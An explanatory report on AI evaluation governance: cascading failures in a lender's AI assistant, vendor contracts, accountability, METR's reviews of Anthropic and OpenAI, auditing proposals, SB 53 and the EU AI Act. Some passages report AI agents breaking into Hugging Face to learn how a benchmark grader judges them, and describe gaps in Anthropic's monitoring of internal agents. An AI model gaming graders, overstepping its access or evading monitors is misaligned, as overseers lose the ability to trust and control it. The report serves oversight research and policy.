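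The developer tested the model and found that it follows instructions. The vendor tested date changes and refunds separately on a demonstration account, and both worked. The lender tested nothing because it already had two good reports, although only the lender has the model, the tools, the fee rules and the loan software in one place.

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this kind of interaction a "cascade". In their example, an employee having a stressful day tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late. An outside AI service then classifies the situation as a crisis, another model writes a response to match, and the exchange ends in a formal report to the employer.

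Tests of the model alone would miss this, because the model responded sensibly to what it received. A test of the whole chatbot might reveal the unwanted report without showing which component caused it. Each company usually sees and controls only its own components. Neumann and Singh argue that, as a result, typically nobody can observe all of them and how they interact. An openly available model would help only a little, since the software around it can still be hidden. Agents make the problem harder because they may choose their tools while they work, so the combination in use today may differ from the one tested last week.

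Neumann and Singh support their argument with invented examples and a survey of auditing research. They don't estimate how many real failures come from interactions and how many from a single faulty part. The lender can switch off date changes as soon as a test shows the free extensions, before it finds the cause. It still needs to find the cause to know which company should fix the problem and whether another product has the same one.

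The April bank guidance gives banks a reason to look beyond the vendor's report. The Federal Reserve and the other regulators accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they still consider validation important, whether the bank's own staff or outsiders do it. They say a bank should understand the product's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its output with actual outcomes. The bank should also document, justify and evaluate any changes it makes to the product. This passage would cover a credit scorer that the lender bought. It doesn't formally cover the refund assistant, but following the same advice would have led the lender to test it.

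The 2011 guidance set more expectations for banks, including getting evidence from vendors about how they developed a model and planning for a vendor's failure. Sullivan & Cromwell warn banks that rely heavily on vendors to think carefully before dropping their plans for a vendor's failure. A backup plan also makes honest testing easier, because if the lender has no other way to answer its customers, its managers have a strong reason not to look for a fault that would force them to switch off the assistant.

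### What a contract can secure

The lender can close part of the gap before it buys the product, by asking for test results, notice of changes and a right to test.

The contract could require the vendor to disclose the version and settings it tested, the number and kinds of tests, the failures and anything it left out. A certificate saying only that the product "passed safety testing" is of little use. The lender could then compare the vendor's and developer's reports to look for risks that neither covers. Here, it would see that nobody had tested date changes and refunds together.

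Notice should arrive early enough for a regression test before the change, and it should also cover new instructions, filters and tools. The vendor can't warn the lender about a change the developer never announced, so the vendor needs either a similar promise from the developer or its own nightly checks. It may not get the promise, since some providers don't even document how customers can stay on one fixed version of a model.

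Without a contractual right to test, the lender might break the vendor's terms of use by attacking the assistant, even if it uses only made-up customers. The contract should allow such attacks, provide a test environment that can't move real money, and let the lender hire outside testers and share the results with its regulator. It should also let the lender delay an update or leave the contract if a test goes badly, because otherwise the lender may have to keep paying for a product it has found to be unsafe.

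A small lender may not get all of this from a large vendor, since even the large firms in APRA's review often lacked such rights. If a vendor refuses to allow testing, the lender can still test its own tools and limit what the product can do, for example by requiring an employee to approve every date change.

Compensation from a vendor or insurer is a poor substitute for testing. According to the American Banker opinion article, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, while courts are placing liability on the company that deploys the AI. If the lender pays the vendor $60,000 a year and loses $120,000 to wrong refunds in a month, it can recover at most half from the vendor. The cap also gives the vendor less reason to look for faults that could cost more than that amount. Insurance may not cover the rest, because since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording they can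 use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

### Who should have the final say

The deployer has a good claim to choose what is tested, because it knows what the system is for and whom a failure would hurt. For example, only the lender knows that its loan software calculates late fees from the original date. But the deployer also wants to launch its product and pays for any delay, and it may not know how language models tend to fail. If it chooses alone, it might test whether the assistant is polite but not whether it follows instructions hidden in a letter.

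The developer knows those failures much better. It has seen attacks on many customers' products, and it can test a dangerous ability once for all of them. But it doesn't know the lender's fee rules, can't examine every deployment, and earns more if customers launch quickly. The vendor knows a little about both the model and the setting, but it also has an interest in selling its product.

The deployer's risk team has less to gain from a launch than the business owner, the developer or the vendor. But it works for the deployer and relies on the others for information. It may also favor tests that are easy to defend after a failure over those that would find the most serious faults.

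Each party should decide the part it knows best. The developer can choose which of the model's abilities to test and tell its customers about known weaknesses. Inside the lender, the risk function should choose which systems to test, using information from system owners and vendors. Owners could be allowed to add systems to the list but not remove them. An executive could overrule the risk function, but only with written reasons that internal audit can read later. This arrangement does not change the legal duties of providers and deployers.

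### One accountable person

Someone also has to answer for the result. The American Banker article asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for every AI agent in its critical processes: "not the committee, not the function, the human". Naming an individual makes sense because committee members can easily assume that someone else asked about testing, while a manager whose name is on the record is more likely to ask.

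In the UK, financial regulators can hold senior managers personally accountable for the areas they run. In January 2026, a committee of MPs asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year how this applies to harm caused by AI (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). The MPs wanted to know how much assurance managers should have that their AI is safe. They also asked how well managers should understand the systems they are responsible for (The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*). In April, the committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA (Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026)).

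The obvious objection to naming a responsible person is that no single person sees the whole system. If Neumann and Singh are right, even a diligent manager at the lender can't observe the developer's model, the vendor's filters and every interaction between them. The American Banker article partly concedes this. Under the old guidance, a bank could name an owner and an independent validator for each model, but agents pass their output to one another, so a mistake can spread through several systems with different owners. Naming someone on a form could then only settle in advance who gets blamed.

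This is a good reason not to expect one person to understand everything, but a weaker reason not to make one person accountable. A finance director signs a company's accounts without checking every invoice, and the signature is still useful because the director can demand information, rely on auditors and refuse to sign. The person accountable for the assistant needs similar powers, including the power to switch off its tools. If the head of customer service is accountable but only the IT director can disconnect the refund tool, the lender has named the wrong person or given that person too little authority.

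The lender could make the executive in charge of both customer service and lending responsible for choosing what to test, because date changes and late fees affect both. Before the launch, that executive should receive a short list of what the developer, the vendor and the lender each tested, and another of what nobody tested. If "date changes followed by refunds" is on the second list, the executive can order a test, leave the feature switched off, or accept the risk in writing.

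## Outside evaluators and regulators: who picks what they examine

The lender could pay an outside firm to test date changes followed by refunds. The firm would gain nothing from an early launch, and it would probably know more about attacking language models than the lender's own staff do. But the lender would write the contract, and if the contract covered only the chat, the firm could do excellent work without ever examining a payment.

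Hiring an outsider therefore doesn't settle who chooses the evaluation target. There are four main arrangements:

| Who picks the system | Who sets the scope | Who pays | What access the tester gets | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, which hires a tester | The company, in a contract | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract names, often only the company |
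| The company, which volunteers for a public programme | The company and the tester, within the programme's rules | Whoever the company and tester agree on | Usually the finished application | In Singapore's programme, results stay confidential |
| An independent body | The body | Donors, grants or a levy on the industry | Without consent or a legal power, only what the public can see | The body |
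| A regulator | The regulator, within the law | Taxpayers, or fees from regulated firms | Whatever the law lets it demand | The regulator, except for trade secrets |

A company that hires its own tester can switch to a more lenient one the next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Public programmes also leave the first choice of what to test to the company. In Singapore's pilot, companies brought their own applications, and a company that feared a bad result could choose not to take part.

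Independent researchers can pick any system they can examine without permission. The team that checked 391 New York employers didn't ask them first, but it saw only what a job applicant could see. To see more, an independent body needs a legal power or the company's consent. In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, got consent from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR assessed the same kind of risk at all four, but it could not assess a company that declined to take part.

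Regulators can examine AI systems against their owners' wishes, as bank examiners do with banks, but the public may not know how they choose which systems to examine. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a US government framework for deciding which frontier models (the most capable ones) companies can release. Almost nobody outside government knows what the framework contains. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the documents, sued for them and received 132 pages, which by Marcus's account revealed the framework only "very partly".

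### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the best recent example of what an outside evaluator can and can't choose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three routes to catastrophe: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical or biological weapons. In October, METR published a review of the misalignment part, assessing whether Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

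For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, so they ran no new tests. They call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts. The reviewers changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

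Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is less reassuring than the conclusion that risk is low, because limited capability stops being a protection once the models improve.

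The internal, unredacted version also contained examples missing from the public one, which led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), about half of the text that Anthropic's internal agents handle passes through a monitor at some point, and a further filter selects about 50 agent runs a week for researchers to read. The public report states that the monitoring doesn't reach all agents and that there are simple ways to disable it. Only the internal version describes the specific weaknesses, because Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search engines and training data.

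Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the weaknesses in the monitoring, since publishing them might teach a future model how to avoid the monitors. But an evaluator who saw only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. The scope of an evaluation therefore has to specify what evidence the evaluator may see, as well as which system or claim to examine.

Anthropic also chose the subject of METR's review by writing the claims that METR assessed. The misalignment section concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and one that the contents page lists only as "Model 2". It deals largely with how Anthropic uses its models internally, and it treats catastrophic harm from outside use as less likely. That is a sensible priority for a report about catastrophes, but it makes the review of almost no use for judging ordinary business deployments. A favorable review wouldn't show the lender,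 for example, whether its assistant pays the right customer.

### Why more access can leave the public with less evidence

Shortly before METR published that review, Anthropic agreed to let it see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings but can still require them to remove certain sensitive material.

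Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from such access. An evaluator with full access might still be unable to show others why its conclusion is right, or might not understand the material, and METR ran into both problems within weeks.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

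Set beside an investigation that METR carried out at OpenAI in the summer, the two Anthropic documents show how access and publication can pull in different directions:

| METR's work in 2026 | What it set out to judge | Access | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hacking incident, August | Seven questions agreed in advance | Six days on OpenAI's premises | Could redact; cut nothing important to the conclusions |
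| Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | One section of a risk report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; cut nothing |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | How far AI speeds up the work | Extensive non-public data | Could redact; removed most of the best evidence |

The evaluators with the least access to Anthropic could publish everything they wrote, while those with the most had to leave out much of their reasoning. Three cases about different subjects don't establish a general rule, but an obvious possible reason is that a report by evaluators who have seen a company's secrets could reveal more to its competitors.

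METR secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures let readers know that evidence is missing, although they still can't check it.

Deeper access was still useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used the same non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for research automation. In May, with less material, METR (2026) had reviewed the same topic in an earlier report. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had summarised a staff survey by counting a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably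 have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own evaluations supported it.

An evaluator may need to look beyond the incident that prompted its work, as METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents shows. The agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR's investigators concluded the break-in was reconnaissance within a much larger project, in which agents were trying to work out how a benchmark's grader would judge them. An investigator limited to the break-in might have described it accurately but missed the reason for it.

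### Are the evaluators independent, and are there enough of them?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

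Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. The end of the veto answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still cancel the arrangement. Social ties make it harder for a sceptic to trust a favourable conclusion, especially when the evidence is secret. They don't prove that METR softened its findings, however, and its October review was unflattering. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

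Even a fully independent evaluator would need methods that work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity, thinks the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "auditing". AI companies rarely make claims about risk that are structured enough to audit, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A company may also have trained its model, perhaps by accident, to do well on the alignment tests an outsider would use.

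Capacity is a problem too. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI systems' capabilities are growing faster than the ability to check them, and calls for public, standardised testing tools. Taylor runs an AI company, but such tools would help small evaluators that can't build every test themselves. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models.

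### The proposal to audit whole companies

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system of "frontier AI auditing". Auditors would get secure access to non-public information, verify what leading developers say about safety and security, and compare their practices with relevant standards. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

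| Level | What the audit involves | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on the company's information and mainly assess a particular system | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and consider risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
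| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider the whole company because a single model or product can be the wrong unit to audit. An audit of released products would miss a dangerous model that a developer never releases but lets its own staff use, or stores so insecurely that someone steals it.

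A broad audit can be shallow, however. If auditors have 100 days to examine a developer's 20 products, they can spend an average of five days on each. Brundage and colleagues would let individual audits focus on particular areas, provided that auditors together cover the developer's software, hardware and governance. Someone would have to track which areas had not been covered.

The proposal would also shift some of the choice from the company to the auditor. Auditors could set their own measures and change the scope as problems emerged, while the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Several authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models and could gain work from such a system. Their proposal therefore needs close examination, though they also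 know from this work where current arrangements fail.

### Who might choose in future

One proposal, not yet adopted in December 2026, is an industry standards body for AI modelled on financial self-regulation. In the US, most securities brokers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that its members fund and a government agency supervises. The Authority writes rules, decides which members to examine and can expel them. An AI version could hire specialists more easily than a government department, and a developer couldn't dismiss an examiner it disliked. But the largest members would probably supply much of the money and expertise, so they might steer the rules towards risks they already handle well.

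Brundage and colleagues recommend a different model from finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. Its inspectors choose which audits to re-examine, partly by risk and partly at random, and the audit firms have no say. An AI equivalent could re-examine a few audits and withdraw the accreditation of an auditor that had accepted too narrow a scope. The AI equivalent was also still a proposal in December.

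Making audits mandatory wouldn't by itself change who chooses what they examine. New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools, but employers decide whether the law covers them and hire the auditors. For frontier models, several companies, including Anthropic, have pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This pledge leaves each company free to negotiate what the evaluator sees. A useful audit law would therefore have to specify who sets the audit's scope, as well as its deadline.

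California's SB 53, already in force, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require them to use any. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while government bodies verify what they say. They conclude that California still needs a stronger system of evaluators for this verification. Their November report offers non-binding advice on carrying out the law. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks and could use the advice too.

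Few people understand this work. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one author has moved to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. An adviser has moved to OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise but make strict independence difficult.

Congress could also override parts of SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules. Evaluators who plan around California's law have reason to watch the draft.

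### When an EU authority doubts that a system is low-risk

European regulators have clearer powers to choose which systems they examine. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law. Suppose the vendor of the lender's hiring tool claims the tool is exempt from the high-risk rules because it only prepares files for a recruiter. Article 80 of the AI Act requires an authority to evaluate the vendor's classification if it has sufficient reason to think the tool is high-risk.

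An authority that disagrees with the vendor must order it to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline. The vendor faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the tool to get around the rules. The authority can also use the EU register of exempted systems to decide which ones to check, without waiting for a complaint.

General EU product law lets authorities demand documents and inspect premises without notice. They can also obtain samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector could pose as a small employer, buy the hiring tool and see whether it ranks applicants. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also gives authorities access to training and test data, and to source code if other checks prove insufficient. A vendor might resist these additional demands until the authority has settled whether its system is high-risk.

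These powers have gaps. An authority needs a reason to doubt a vendor's claim, but the vendor no longer has to put its reasoning in the register. Article 80 is also written for vendors that claim the exemption, so an authority would have to rely on its general powers against a vendor that says its product isn't on the high-risk list at all. The high-risk duties for hiring tools start only in December 2027, so an authority that found a misclassified hiring tool today couldn't enforce them yet.

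The refund assistant is not on the list. An authority can act against any AI system that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, but a few wrong refunds are unlikely to qualify. The European Commission can run its own evaluation of the general-purpose model behind the assistant, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. It has had those enforcement powers since August 2026.

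### Do companies steer evaluators towards safe targets?

The main objection to letting companies choose is that they will offer their safest systems, and they have the motive and opportunity to do so. But the METR cases don't fit the simplest version of this objection, because neither company chose a safe topic. Anthropic submitted its claims about misalignment, and OpenAI let investigators examine a serious hacking incident. The companies had more influence over the evidence that reached the public. These cases also don't show what other companies kept from evaluators, or which companies never invited any.

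Those who favor letting companies choose what is tested reply that outsiders don't know enough to choose well. An outsider looking at the lender's inventory would probably pick the credit scorer, and might never think to test a date change combined with a refund. Legal power to examine companies doesn't solve this by itself. New York City's enforcement department had that power over employers, yet it missed most of the possible breaches that state auditors later found at the same companies.

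A simple example shows how much each side's argument is worth. The lender has 20 systems in its high and medium tiers. Suppose four have serious faults, an outside firm can test five, and a test always reveals a fault. If the firm picks all five at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty system is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{16}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = 1 - \frac{4{,}368}{15{,}504} \approx 0.72$$

Here $\binom{20}{5}$ is the number of ways to pick five systems from 20, and $\binom{16}{5}$ is the number of ways to pick five from the 16 without faults. The result changes if the lender picks some of the systems and knows where the faults are:

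| Who picks the five systems | Lender hides the faulty systems | Lender offers at least one faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| The lender picks all five | 0% | 100% |
| The lender picks three, and the firm draws two at random from the rest | 43% | 100% |
| The firm picks all five at random | 72% | 72% |

When a company and an outside evaluator choose the systems together, the evaluator can use what an honest company knows but has less protection against a dishonest one. The example overstates how well a company can steer the choice, because a lender that has never tested its systems doesn't know which ones are faulty. It also understates how well an outside firm could choose, because one that had read the inventory, the complaints and the earlier test reports should do better than a random draw.

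The objection and the reply therefore support much the same arrangement. The company should have to share what it knows, and the evaluator should make at least some of the final choices. If the company refuses to show evaluators its inventory, its complaint that outsiders choose badly isn't very convincing.

### Little of this debate concerns ordinary businesses

Nearly all the arguments in autumn 2026 about embedded evaluators, assurance levels and SB 53 concerned a few frontier developers. Even an AAL-4 audit of the developer behind the lender's assistant wouldn't cover a refund tool the lender built itself.

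The frontier arrangements also wouldn't scale to ordinary deployers. METR placed six people inside one company, and there are far too many lenders, hospitals and recruiters to do that at each one. An outside body that wanted to examine their systems would have to choose a sample, and it would need the power to inspect those systems from the inside.

In the meantime, the lender can use some of the better terms in its own contracts. It could show the testing firm its whole inventory, let the firm choose two of the five systems, and allow it to trace a fault beyond the agreed scope. The firm should list in its report anything it asked to see and didn't get. If the lender refused the firm's request for the loan software's late-fee rules, the board would then know to ask why.
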